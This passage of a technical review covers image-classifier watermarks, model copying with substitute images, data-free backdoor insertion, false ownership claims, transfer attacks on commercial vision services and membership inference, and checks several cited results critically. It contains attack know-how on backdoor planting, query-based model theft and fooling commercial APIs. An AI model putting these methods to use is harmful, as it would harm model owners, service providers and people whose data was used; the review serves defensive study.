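On CIFAR-10, weight perturbation lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with the overlay and 0.6 with the square. But it raised the success rate after the harshest fine-tuning test from 19.94% to 57.52% for the overlay and from 12.81% to 24.19% for the square. That test used a tenth of the original training images. With all of them, the gain ranged from 55 points for the overlay to less than half a point for the square.

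The next table shows success rates on substitute images, in per cent. The copies in the last column were made with the Knockoff Nets procedure, using ImageNet photographs and the watermarked model's probabilities.

| Task and trigger | Model without a watermark | Watermarked model | After the harshest fine-tuning test | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 4.87 | 95.66 | 57.52 | 95.47 |
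| CIFAR-10, square | 4.81 | 94.23 | 24.19 | 90.51 |
| CIFAR-100, square | 0.01 | 87.61 | 7.00 | 70.40 |
| CIFAR-100, invisible | 0.02 | 58.34 | 12.32 | 6.22 |
| Traffic signs, smooth | 1.45 | 94.42 | 74.31 | 94.19 |
| Traffic signs, overlay | 2.20 | 75.13 | 6.84 | 76.66 |

Yu and colleagues also ran the same fine-tuning test on watermarks made with the original CIFAR-10 images. The success rate fell to 4.13% with the overlay and 3.42% with the square, and they conclude that watermarks from substitute images last much longer. However, they measured each watermark on the kind of image used to make it. On marked CIFAR-10 images, the substitute-data watermarks had success rates of 44.34% with the overlay and 7.82% with the square after fine-tuning. The advantage is still large for the overlay but only about four percentage points for the square.

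Most of the watermarks also survived copying, although the copier's photographs did not contain the trigger. Yu and colleagues suggest that the copy learned the watermark from the probabilities. If so, a copy trained only on top labels might learn less of it, but they did not test this.

The weak case is the invisible trigger on CIFAR-100, with 6.22% success in the copy. In a check with 450 marked images, a number reported as sufficient for verification, the copy would produce about 28 successes and the unmarked model fewer than one. Chance variation among images is unlikely to explain this gap. But the 0.02% success rate without a watermark comes from a single model, so it is little evidence of how high other unmarked models might score.

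A thief may also copy a model and then try to remove the watermark from the copy. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) report a removal method that cut the success of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%, though they did not test the single-photograph scheme. Their own watermark groups varied, unrelated images into one artificial class. It kept at least 70.15% success in copies after the same attack, but it also uses images from the model's own task. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), a scheme designed to mark copies, averaged 61.4% success in copies made by three data-free methods.

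### Using generated images

Li and Wang use images from a generator instead of a photograph. They train the generator against a temporary substitute, as in the contest between networks described earlier, and keep it after training. While the target model learns the triggers, they use the generated images to keep its logits close to their old values. The loss term for this is the sum of absolute differences between the old and new logits, with a weight of 5, and there are ten generated images for each trigger image.

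Their watermark also works differently. Yu and colleagues teach the model one response to a trigger that can appear on many images, whereas Li and Wang teach it 50 particular images, each with its own pseudorandom label. A secret key determines both the images and the labels through a chain of codes:

(u_{N−1}, u_N) = h(key), and u_n = g(u_{n+1}, u_{n+2})

The functions h and g are *one-way*: anyone can compute them, but nobody can practically work backwards from an output to its input. With five codes, the owner gets u₄ and u₅ from the key, then computes u₃, u₂ and u₁ in turn. To prove ownership, the owner reveals u₁, u₂ and u₃ with their images and labels. The judge confirms that g(u₂, u₃) gives u₁ and queries the suspect model with the images. An eavesdropper who sees this evidence can't compute u₄, so the owner can use later codes in another dispute. The single-photograph scheme lacks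 this protection once the marked images become public.

In Li and Wang's tests on four image tasks, generated images preserved ordinary accuracy best, even compared with real training images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the real images were paired with ordinary labels and the generated ones with the old model's logits. Training the model to match the old model's logits on real images might have worked better still.

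They also adjusted each trigger image in advance so that its label would persist through later fine-tuning. This helped, but accuracy on simple triggers often fell to chance when the attacker knew how the owner had made them. Pruning the network until the adjusted triggers stopped working lowered ordinary accuracy by 25.5 to 41.3 points, which would make the stolen model nearly useless.

Training the generator takes longer than making a set of crops. Yan, Li and Wang (2024) argue in *Data-Free Watermark for Deep Neural Networks by Truncated Adversarial Distillation* that a watermark doesn't need a fully trained generator. The new model starts from the old model's weights, so the easy images the generator produces early in training are enough to keep the new model's behavior from drifting. They stop training the generator when the loss stops falling rapidly.

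| Task and network | Full training time | Shortened time | Accuracy with full training | Accuracy with shortened training | Accuracy before watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 h 39 min | 51 min | 95.26% | 95.23% | 95.34% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3 h 35 min | 60 min | 77.32% | 77.28% | 77.91% |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-34 | 1 h 52 min | 44 min | 77.94% | 77.29% | 78.23% |

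These watermarks reduced accuracy by less than one point, compared with two or three for the single photograph. But memorising 100 noise images probably disturbs a network less than learning a trigger that must work on thousands of crops, and Yan and colleagues did not use weight perturbation. All their triggers still worked after 50 passes of fine-tuning on a fifth of the original data.

They also compared generated images with plain noise in the holding term. Noise worked better than no holding term, but generated images worked better still, especially on the larger pictures in Caltech-101, which covers 101 kinds of object.

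### Changing only some of the weights

Two schemes from 2025 protect the model's ordinary behaviour by limiting which weights change. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents one in which the server's operator gives each participant's version of the model a different watermark, so that a leak can be traced.

Halfway through training, the server selects the 1% of weights closest to zero, which probably matter least to the main task. From then on, it averages only the other 99% across participants. In every round, it trains the selected weights in each participant's version of the model on 100 unrelated images. With ten participants, each version learned a different handwritten digit from MNIST. To trace a leaked model, the server finds which digit the model recognises best.

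Across four image tasks, the server attributed 99.58% of the models to the right participant, and accuracy fell by 0.54 points on average. Using 0.5% of the weights reduced correct attributions to 84.17%, and using 50 images per participant reduced them to 54.17%. Images of house numbers and synthetic noise patterns worked as well as images of digits. However, participants keep training on real data after each insertion, which can repair any damage, while an owner who watermarks a finished model once doesn't do this further training.

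Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, need neither a substitute dataset nor any fine-tuning. Their method edits the weights directly:

1. Pick a random direction in the space of one layer's features and use it as the weights of a *detector* neuron.
2. Adjust an image until its features point strongly in that direction. This image becomes the trigger.
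3. Set the detector's threshold so that it outputs zero for ordinary images.
4. Set the next layer's weights so that a strong signal from the detector produces the chosen class.

The method works because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to almost any given vector. For example, a 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels has 2,304 weights, so the cosine between a random filter and a fixed input is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The trigger image can score far higher because the owner optimised it for that. Sutton and colleagues derive a computable upper limit on how often other inputs will set off the detector.

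A silent detector doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary images, so a copy made by querying the model with such images should not inherit the watermark. The method suits an owner who is more worried about theft of the model file than about copying through queries.

### What a t-test on the outputs can prove

A high success rate helps an owner only if models that aren't copies score low. Yu and colleagues add a t-test that compares the logits of the suspect model and an unmarked model on the marked images. They treat a p-value below 0.05 as proof that the suspect is a copy. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if both sets of logits came from the same distribution, but Yu and colleagues describe it as the probability that the two models behave similarly.

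The test shows that the suspect differs from one unmarked model, which is not evidence that it came from the owner's model. Two independently trained classifiers will usually differ too, because their weights, data and logit scales are different. With enough images, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. If the logits in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.15 between their averages gives a p-value of about 0.02 with 450 images per model. With 45,000 images per model, a difference of 0.014 is significant.

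The reported results show that the p-value doesn't reliably indicate how much of the watermark remains. For the square trigger on CIFAR-10, the watermark's success rate was 97.93% after mild pruning, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. After the harshest fine-tuning, the success rate fell to 24.19%, but the p-value was about 3 × 10⁻²⁴¹, which is far stronger evidence of a watermark.

A judge needs to know how often a model that wasn't copied from the owner's would pass the watermark test. Estimating this requires collecting models trained independently for the same task, preferably with different designs and data, and running the marked images through each one. If none of 30 models passes, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 models with no passes. An owner who has lost the training data can't easily train these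 models and may have to borrow them from other developers.

Two controls that take less work are also useful. One is to send the suspect model the same images without the trigger. If it still gives them the chosen class, its response to the triggered images is not evidence of a watermark. The other is to put an unmarked model through the changes that the suspect model may have undergone. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the rate at which an unmarked model gave the chosen class to images with the overlay from 4.87% to 7.41%, so the original figure would have been too low a baseline.

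Pseudorandom labels make the calculation easier. If the labels are independent of the suspect model, its predictions should match about one in ten of them on a ten-class task, even if it strongly favours some classes. A suspect model shown 20 of Li and Wang's trigger images would have about a 0.04% chance of matching at least eight labels by luck. Li and Wang's published formula for this test leaves out the standard error, evidently by mistake, and as printed even a perfect score would fail at the 5% level.

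That calculation assumes that the owner fixed the key beforehand. Someone who tried thousands of keys on an existing model would eventually find one that passed by luck. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) therefore requires the owner to publish a timestamped cryptographic hash of the key before deployment. The hash reveals nothing useful about the key, but it would expose any later change. The scheme trains on the owner's original data, but publishing a hash would work equally well with substitute images.

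Timestamps also help when a thief adds a second watermark. Yan and colleagues warn that methods like theirs let anyone who has a model's weights add one without its training data. The stolen version then contains both watermarks, and the earlier timestamped record should settle the dispute.

### False claims of ownership

Even an early timestamp doesn't prove that a claim is honest. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied accusers who register their evidence before the suspect model exists. Slightly altered images that fool one classifier often fool others trained for the same task, often in the same way. A dishonest accuser can therefore register such images as triggers, without watermarking anything, and later claim ownership of models that other people trained independently.

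To decide a claim, a judge sets a threshold for the share of trigger images on which the suspect's model must give the registered label. The judge can use the highest rate among independent models, the lowest rate among known copies, or an average of the rates for both groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested all three thresholds against six schemes. The table shows the results, in per cent, for one scheme, which assigns random labels to unrelated images. The accuser's and suspect's models had different designs and separate training data. The researchers had no information about the design or data of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service.

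| Suspect model | Threshold from independent models | Average threshold | Threshold from copies | Rate reached by the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 15.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 |
| Amazon Rekognition, on faces | 25.7 | 42.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 |

The false claims passed every threshold in the table and the average threshold for all six schemes. Labels computed from a secret key did not prevent them. For one scheme that uses such labels, a false claim reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10, above the average threshold of 38.5%. Li and Wang's scheme might also be vulnerable, because it lets the owner adjust trigger images within a small tolerance. Whether that allows a false claim depends on the size of the tolerance, and nobody appears to have tested it.

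Unlike a watermark, a *fingerprint* identifies a model without changing it, using a set of test images. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that false ownership claims also succeed against several fingerprinting methods, and proposes fingerprints tied to a specific target output as a remedy.

Developers can also make their models less sensitive to altered images. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 suspect model this way, the false claim's rate fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, still slightly above the average threshold. The model's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%, so an innocent developer would have to give up some accuracy to guard against a dishonest claim.

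A better safeguard is for the judge to run the registered images through several independent models and reject the claim if those models also appear stolen. The judge has to keep these models private and limit the number of claims, because an accuser who could query the models might find images that make only the suspect model appear stolen.

Alternatively, the judge can choose the triggers. This works well with substitute data, because the judge could pick any detailed photograph, a trigger and a class, and the owner could insert the watermark without any original images. But the judge would have to do this for every model before its release, including the many that nobody disputes.

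## How data quality affects copied and backdoored models

Yu and colleagues watermarked classifiers using crops from a single photograph, which usually lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only two or three points. Crops made the same way produced a poor copy of a strong ImageNet classifier. Copying and fine-tuning use similar substitute datasets, but copying depends much more on image quality.

### Copies from three kinds of image

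In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues tested how data quality affects copied models. Their targets were three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only the top label for each image. SimpleNet, a small network with about five million weights, was 91.76% accurate. The other two were ResNet-34s with 21 million weights. The one trained from random weights reached 93.61%, and the one that started from ImageNet weights reached 97.14%.

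They made 180 attempts to copy each target, one for each combination of three copy designs, three image sources, five query budgets and four ways of choosing or altering the images. The sources were CIFAR-10's own training images, photographs of the same ten classes from CINIC-10, and pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts naming the classes. Each source supplied up to 45,000 training images and another 5,000 for choosing the training settings. The table shows the fidelity, in per cent, of ResNet-18 copies on CIFAR-10's test images.

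| Images | Queries | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, random start | ResNet-34 target, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 81.31 | 82.50 | 82.68 |
| Original | 45,000 | 91.71 | 93.40 | 95.44 |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 68.76 | 71.49 | 73.41 |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 87.83 | 89.64 | 91.76 |
| Generated | 1,000 | 65.86 | 66.32 | 67.10 |
| Generated | 45,000 | 78.78 | 77.28 | 74.00 |

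For every target, 1,000 original images produced a better copy than 45,000 generated ones. Adding more generated images steadily improved the copies of the two weaker targets, but not those of the strongest. For the strongest target, fidelity was 72.14% with 5,000 generated images, 69.16% with 20,000 and 74.00% with 45,000. With CINIC-10, fidelity rose at every step for all three targets.

The most accurate target was the easiest to copy with 45,000 photographs from either collection, but the hardest with 45,000 generated pictures. One possible but untested explanation is that its labels for generated pictures revealed little beyond the class named in the prompt, whereas SimpleNet's unexpected labels may have revealed more about its decision boundaries. On a held-out set of generated pictures, the most accurate target's label matched the prompt 96.78% of the time, compared with 88.46% for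 SimpleNet.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a copier's images should be at least as complex as the original training images. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because CINIC-10 and the generated set differ in realism as well as complexity. Frank and Davis's results suggest that variety matters more than realism. They trained a CIFAR-10 substitute to 94% accuracy on shader images that depict nothing, although they also used soft labels and heavy augmentation.

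How the pictures were generated may explain their lack of variety. *Man of Steal* (Oliynyk, 2023), a thesis that uses the same three targets, lists the prompts. About thirty kinds of bird had their own prompts, because "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour. But all 5,000 cats came from "cat photo", and the dogs, deer, trucks and aircraft also had one prompt per class. The generator was also instructed to avoid blurry backgrounds, cropped pictures and partial views, which are common in ordinary photographs.

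Some of the generated pictures were wrong, including a deer with two heads, houses with no cat, and a dog in response to a prompt for a cat. Oliynyk thinks the wrong objects were probably the most harmful because they amount to wrong labels. But wrong labels seem unlikely to explain the poor copies, because the target model labelled every picture. If it classified the dog as a dog, that picture was correctly labelled in the substitute dataset.

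People couldn't see the problem either. In a survey, 241 people each saw ten pairs of pictures and tried to pick the real one in each pair. Those who didn't know CIFAR-10 averaged 4.72 correct answers and those who did averaged 4.92, close to the 5 expected from guessing. Oliynyk had picked successful pictures for the survey, so it shows only how convincing the best ones were.

### CIFAR-10 images inside CINIC-10

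The CINIC-10 results would mean little if the copies had trained on CIFAR-10 images. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) built CINIC-10, described in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, by adding 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs to all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They divided the combined images into three subsets of 90,000, each with 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, and put CIFAR-10's entire test set in the test subset.

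A random draw of 45,000 images from one of these subsets would contain about 10,000 from CIFAR-10. Those images could account for the whole CINIC-10 result, because 10,000 original images alone gave 92.31% fidelity against the strongest target, slightly more than the 91.76% from CINIC-10.

Oliynyk and colleagues do not mention the overlap in the paper, but in the thesis Oliynyk removes the CIFAR-10 images, leaving 70,000 images in each subset. The targets have the same accuracies in both works, so the paper very probably uses the filtered collection. If so, the 91.76% comes from different photographs of the same classes.

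The ResNet copies may also have already trained on some of the CINIC-10 photographs at a higher resolution, because they started from ImageNet weights and the rest of CINIC-10 comes from ImageNet. The SimpleNet copies started from random weights, and the three image sources still ranked in the same order. Against the strongest target, SimpleNet copies reached 90.33% fidelity with original images, 81.73% with CINIC-10 and 51.01% with generated pictures. The choice of images mattered more for these copies than for the pretrained ResNet copies.

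### What else limited the copies

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, because copies learn the target's correct answers far better than its mistakes. The limit is approximate, since a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet, trained on the original images, matched its predictions on 91.95% of the test images, just above SimpleNet's 91.76% accuracy.

That copy was also much more accurate than its target, at 96.29%. SimpleNet misclassified 8.24% of the test images. The copy classified most of these correctly (5.94% of the test set), repeated SimpleNet's mistake on 1.60% and made a different mistake on 0.70%.

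The design of the copy made less difference than the images did. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 copies beat ResNet-18 copies for every target and source, but by at most 2.4 points. With 1,000 original or generated images, ResNet-18 copies did better. SimpleNet copies were much worse with small budgets. With 1,000 original images against the strongest target, for example, they reached 48.16% fidelity, compared with 82.68% for ResNet-18. SimpleNet was the only copy design that didn't start from ImageNet weights, so much of this gap may come from the starting weights rather than the design.

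Choosing the generated pictures carefully also helped. With 10,000 queries, Oliynyk and colleagues gained 3.3 to 5.2 points by using active learning instead of random choice. Against the strongest target, this gave 75.61%, more than all 45,000 generated pictures had given, but 10,000 randomly chosen CINIC-10 photographs gave 86.38%. Switching to photographs gained about three times as much as selecting generated pictures carefully. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, active learning sometimes made the copy worse, possibly because the half-trained copy's predictions were not yet good enough to identify useful images.

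Comparisons within one experiment, like these, are more trustworthy than comparisons between papers. The field has no standard way of designing or evaluating copying experiments, as Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*.

### Backdoors planted with unrelated images

Fine-tuning tolerates worse images. In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv and colleagues planted backdoors in two ImageNet classifiers, the vision transformer ViT and the convolutional network VGG16. They used the same two-term objective as for watermarks.

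They compared 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five for each class, with celebrity faces and with collages of four faces each. Before modification, ViT was 80.56% accurate and VGG16 was 70.52% accurate. "Success" in the table is the percentage of ImageNet pictures with the trigger that the modified model assigned to the chosen class. The unmodified models assigned 0.11% of these pictures to that class.

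| Substitute images | ViT accuracy | ViT success | VGG16 accuracy | VGG16 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 80.54 | 99.95 | 70.47 | 100.00 |
| Celebrity faces | 79.74 | 100.00 | 69.87 | 99.31 |
| Collages of faces | 80.22 | 100.00 | 70.16 | 99.02 |

Unrelated images worked almost as well as images from ImageNet. Every modified model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and every backdoor worked more than 99% of the time.

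The accuracy figures for faces are uncertain, however. In their main table, Lv and colleagues report 80.22% and 70.16% after training on faces, but in this comparison they give those figures for collages. The success rates in the main table do match the row for faces, so one of the two tables probably has the accuracies in the wrong place, and the advantage of collages over faces may not be real. In their experiment on removing redundant images, ViT lost nearly two points with faces, and they do not explain why it lost less in this comparison.

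Losses were also larger on other tasks. A traffic-sign classifier's accuracy fell from 98.08% to 96.10% after training on CIFAR-100 photographs, and a face recogniser's fell from 79.08% to 77.22% after training on a different collection of faces. A CIFAR-10 classifier lost about one percentage point after training on CIFAR-100 images, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR-10. Success on images from the original tasks ranged from 94.46% to 100%. For the face recogniser, Lv and colleagues used public faces instead of the reconstructed ones that Liu and colleagues had used.

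The term that preserves old predictions mattered far more than the subject of the images. When Lv and colleagues trained on faces without it, the accuracy of both ImageNet classifiers fell to 0.1%, the rate for random guessing among 1,000 classes, though the backdoors still worked almost perfectly. Even with the term, a fixed balance between preserving predictions and learning the backdoor lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 13.7 points. Adjusting the balance during training limited the drop to about one point.

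A shortage of suitable images therefore gives little protection to anyone who publishes a model's weights. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* shows that an attacker can even plant a backdoor without images, by editing a few weights.

### Why copying needs better images

A fine-tuned model starts with what it learned from the original images, whereas a copy has to learn everything from the substitute dataset. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 2a + 3b, where a and b are two features of a picture, and b happens to be zero in every substitute image. A copy that starts with both weights at zero can learn the 2, but its weight for b will stay at zero however many of these images it trains on, so its score will be wrong for real cat pictures in which b is not zero.

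Fine-tuning on the same images starts with both weights correct. The gradient for the second weight is the error in the score multiplied by b. Since b is zero for all of these images, the gradient is also zero and the second weight stays at 3.

This protection can fail when the trigger affects b. If b is 1 in the marked images, training might raise the second weight from 3 to 5. The unmarked images' scores would not change, so training on them would not reverse the increase, and the model would become less accurate on real pictures. Substitute images protect only the parts of a network that they activate. Faces probably protected so much of an ImageNet classifier because they contain edges, textures and shapes that also occur in other photographs.

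Lv and colleagues explain that a network that learns to connect a trigger with a class treats the rest of the picture as background noise, so it matters little whether the background is a face or a ship. This does not always hold, since Yu and colleagues' smooth trigger rarely worked on real traffic signs.

The experiments also differ in their labels. Lv and colleagues had the weights and could match the old model's full outputs, while Oliynyk and colleagues had only the top label for each image. Some of the gap between the results therefore comes from poorer labels rather than poorer images, but the gap is very wide. A few thousand faces preserved nearly all of a 1,000-class model's accuracy, while 45,000 pictures of the right ten classes produced a copy that disagreed with its target on a quarter of the test images.

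### Altered images that fool a service

People who copy a model for reconnaissance mainly want to use the copy to find *adversarial examples*, pictures altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. If the target also mislabels a picture that was altered to make the copy mislabel it, the attack has *transferred*.

Altered images that fool a copy may not fool its target, even when the copy has high fidelity on ordinary images. Oliynyk and colleagues altered images with DeepFool, a program that looks for the smallest change that flips the copy's label. Between 0% and 16% of these images transferred to the target, depending on the copy, although some copies had more than 95% fidelity. The researchers suspect the changes were too small. If a copy switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.50 on some scale and its target switches at 0.53, DeepFool will stop just past 0.50, where the target still labels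 the image "cat". The two models would agree on nearly all ordinary images, because few fall between 0.50 and 0.53.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested commercial image services run by Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They trained their local models on public images with public labels, not on the services' answers, so the models were not copies. The two tasks were recognising ten kinds of object from ImageNet, with about 500 pictures of each, and classifying 10,000 photographs of faces by gender. For each task they altered 200 pictures, using 180 combinations of local model, training data and method of alteration.

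On average, the altered pictures transferred poorly, but every type of attack had a success rate significantly above zero, and some combinations succeeded reliably. Rules from laboratory tests often did not hold. A local network of medium depth could do better than both shallower and deeper ones, although earlier work had favoured simple local models, and no single design was best.

Success against a CIFAR-10 or MNIST classifier is weak evidence of success against a commercial service, partly because of the images used. Commercial services are designed for detailed photographs, and Amazon's labelled a small handwritten zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol" without naming the digit. Mao and colleagues therefore used pictures at least 384 pixels wide. They expect transfer to improve when the local training data is more like the service's own, but these companies have far more images than an outsider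 can collect.

### Testing who was in the training data

A copy can also help someone work out whether a particular record was in the target's training set, for example whether a patient took part in a trial. This is called *membership inference*, and it relies on memorisation. When a record is altered, an overfitted model is more likely to keep the same prediction if the record was in its training set.

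If the target returns only top labels, an earlier method needed about 10,000 queries to test one record. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) uses the queries to make a copy of the target, then tests records on the copy without further access to the target. A million queries would be enough to test 100 records directly or to make one copy that can test any number of them, so direct testing takes fewer queries when there are fewer than 100 records.

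The table shows their results for shopping and hospital records as percentages. The last two columns give the share of records that the method correctly identified as members or non-members.

| Records | Queries | Copy's fidelity | Correct, using the copy | Correct, using the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 10,000 | 59.2 | 56.3 | 84.9 |
| Shopping | 100,000 | 72.7 | 68.0 | 84.9 |
| Shopping | 1,000,000 | 96.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
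| Hospital | 10,000 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 81.0 |
| Hospital | 100,000 | 78.0 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| Hospital | 1,000,000 | 88.6 | 76.6 | 81.0 |

In their discussion, Oksuz and colleagues credit the 100,000-query copy of the shopping model with results that the table lists for the million-query copy. The table is more believable because its figures match the plotted curves. Their written rule also counts records close to the decision boundary as members, which reverses the usual reasoning and is probably a slip.

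The method depends heavily on data. The researchers started each copy with real records amounting to about a tenth of the target's training set, then made more by altering them at random. They expect that starting from purely synthetic records would take more queries and might produce unrealistic records. They also deliberately overfitted the target models. Accuracy was close to 100% on the training records but between 54% and 66% on new ones, so these models revealed more about which records they were trained on than a well-trained model would.

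All three of their datasets were tabular, and they leave images to future work. Their results do not show that a copy trained on unrelated photographs would reveal who was in a face recogniser's training set. Such a copy might match the target's labels on ordinary faces without reproducing the small irregularities that memorised faces left in the target.

### Checking a copy without the original test images

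A builder without the original test images usually sets aside some of the substitute dataset for validation. Oliynyk and colleagues compared such validation scores with scores on CIFAR-10's real test images. The table gives the fidelity of ResNet-18 copies after 45,000 queries.

| Source of training and validation images | Target | Validation fidelity | Test fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 76.02 | 87.83 |
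| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, random start | 77.88 | 89.64 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, ImageNet start | 83.48 | 91.76 |
| Generated | SimpleNet | 90.80 | 78.78 |
| Generated | ResNet-34, random start | 92.94 | 77.28 |
| Generated | ResNet-34, ImageNet start | 97.50 | 74.00 |

The copy with the highest validation score in the table, 97.50%, was the worst. Its validation pictures were as simple as its training pictures, so the score didn't show what it had failed to learn. The 83.48% score with CINIC-10 was misleadingly low, because that dataset's pictures are noisier than CIFAR-10's and the object is often off-centre. An auditor relying on that score would underestimate how good a copy a customer could make.

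The CINIC-10 scores at least ranked the three copies correctly, while scores on the generated pictures reversed the order. A larger validation set from the same source would not help, because chance shifts a score on 5,000 images by only about one percentage point either way, far less than these gaps.

The target's predictions don't reveal the problem either. The strongest target assigned the intended class to 96.78% of the generated validation images and was 97.14% accurate on real test images, so the two sets look about equally difficult by this measure.

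A validation score that stops rising early is a better warning sign. On generated pictures, the score for the copy of the strongest target reached 95.50% after 1,000 queries and gained only two points from the next 44,000. On CINIC-10, it rose from 72.18% to 83.48%. With the original images, test fidelity rose from 82.68% to 95.44%, and Oliynyk and colleagues report that validation scores were very similar. An early plateau near 100% suggests that the images are too easy, but it may also mean that the task is easy, as with clearly written digits, so it is only a reason to look further.

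The more direct check is to validate on images from a different source. A builder with both generated pictures and public photographs can train on one and test on the other, then swap them. In this experiment, CIFAR-10's test images served as the second source and exposed a gap of 23.5 points. A builder without them could try a public collection such as CINIC-10. Even 500 images, which would require 500 extra queries, would measure fidelity to within about four points, enough to reveal a gap of that size.

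The second source may be easier or harder than the images the target was built for, so the builder should report the score for each source separately. Scores of 97% on one source and 75% on another would average 86%, which doesn't describe performance on either source.

### Checking a modified model

Someone who has fine-tuned a model can compare it directly with the old version. Lv and colleagues use *logit similarity*, the average cosine between the logits of the old model f and the new model f′ over n unmarked images:

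S = (1/n) Σ_x cos(f′(x), f(x))

They measured it on substitute images, which anyone making the change would have, and on images from the original task. The last row of the table shows an older method, TrojanNet, which attaches a small extra network to the classifier without changing the existing weights. The accuracy losses in the first two rows come from the main results table, where the figures for faces may be wrong.

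| Modified model | Similarity on substitute images | Similarity on original images | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.9891 | 0.9857 | 0.34 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.9994 | 0.9976 | 0.36 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9934 | 0.9981 | 1.98 |
| Face recogniser | 0.9861 | 0.9893 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9999 | 0.9746 | 1.01 |
| TrojanNet, ImageNet | 0.6552 | 0.9717 | 0.47 |

For the five fine-tuned models, the similarity between new and old outputs differs by at most 0.026 between substitute and original images. Fine-tuning had pushed the new outputs towards the old ones on substitute images by changing weights that also affect the outputs on original images. Similarity on one kind of image predicts similarity on the other when a change affects both in the same way.

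TrojanNet does not meet that condition. Its extra network outputs zeros for most ImageNet pictures, so the classifier's logits hardly change. But the substitute images were faces, which the extra network misclassified as containing the trigger. This changed the logits for the faces, so the similarity of 0.6552 greatly overstated the damage to ordinary predictions.

Similarity on substitute images can also be too high. In the cat example above, it would be perfect even though the change had damaged the model's scores for real cats. None of the models in the table shows a large error of this kind, but the CIFAR-10 classifier comes closest, with a similarity of 0.9999 on substitute images and 0.9746 on real ones.

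Even on the original images, similarity is a poor guide to accuracy. The traffic-sign model has the highest similarity in that column and also the largest loss. The top label can change while the cosine stays high. If the logits go from (3.0, 2.9, 0) to (2.9, 3.0, 0), for example, the cosine is 0.9994. The cosine can also drop when the probabilities stay the same, as when adding 10 to each of the logits 3, 1 and 0 gives a cosine of only 0.80. Subtracting each image's average logit first removes this second problem. To catch the first, the owner should also count how often the two models give the same top label.

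The trigger also needs to be tested on images from outside the substitute data. The smallest trigger that Lv and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 74.16% on substitute images but 51.97% on real ones.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

The tests in this table need no original images. Some of them follow from the experiments above but have not been tried in them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
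|---|---|---|
| A copy's validation fidelity passes 95% after very few queries | The images are too simple, or the task is easy | Measure fidelity on a few hundred images from another source |
| Validation fidelity is low but keeps rising with more queries | The images are harder than those the target normally receives | Test on clearer pictures of the same classes, and report both scores |
| More images from the same source bring no steady improvement | The new images repeat what the copy has already learned | Spend the next queries on a different source and compare the gain |
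| A copy does suspiciously well with public photographs | The collection contains some of the target's training or test images | Check how the publisher assembled it, and remove known overlaps |
| A copy is more accurate than its target | It has learned the task without the target's mistakes | Measure agreement on labelled public images that the target misclassifies |
| Fidelity is high, but altered images do not transfer | The decision boundaries differ slightly, or the alterations are too small | Repeat the test with several sizes of alteration |
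| The trigger works, but ordinary predictions have collapsed | The training did too little to preserve the old predictions | Compare top labels with the old model's on unmarked images |
| Logit similarity is low on one source and high on another | Part of the modified model reacts to one kind of image, or all its logits have shifted | Subtract the average logit, then compare top labels source by source |
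| Logit similarity is high, but labels have changed | The top two scores were close and have swapped places | Count label changes in each class |
| The trigger works on substitute images but rarely on others | The model has learned the trigger together with the look of the substitute images | Add the trigger to images from an unused source |

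## How a provider can detect and limit such use

To detect copying, a company that sells a classifier's predictions has to rely on the images customers send and the answers it returns, because it can rarely examine a suspected copy while someone is building it.

### Signs in the queries

Queries used to build a substitute dataset can differ from ordinary use in several ways. Images altered in fixed steps lie at unusually regular distances from one another. Images from an unrelated pool show things the service was not built for, and the target model may label them with low confidence. The predictions may also be spread unusually evenly across the classes. A garage that sends photographs to a ten-class classifier will get "automobile" nearly every time, whereas someone collecting images for every class will get all ten labels about equally often.

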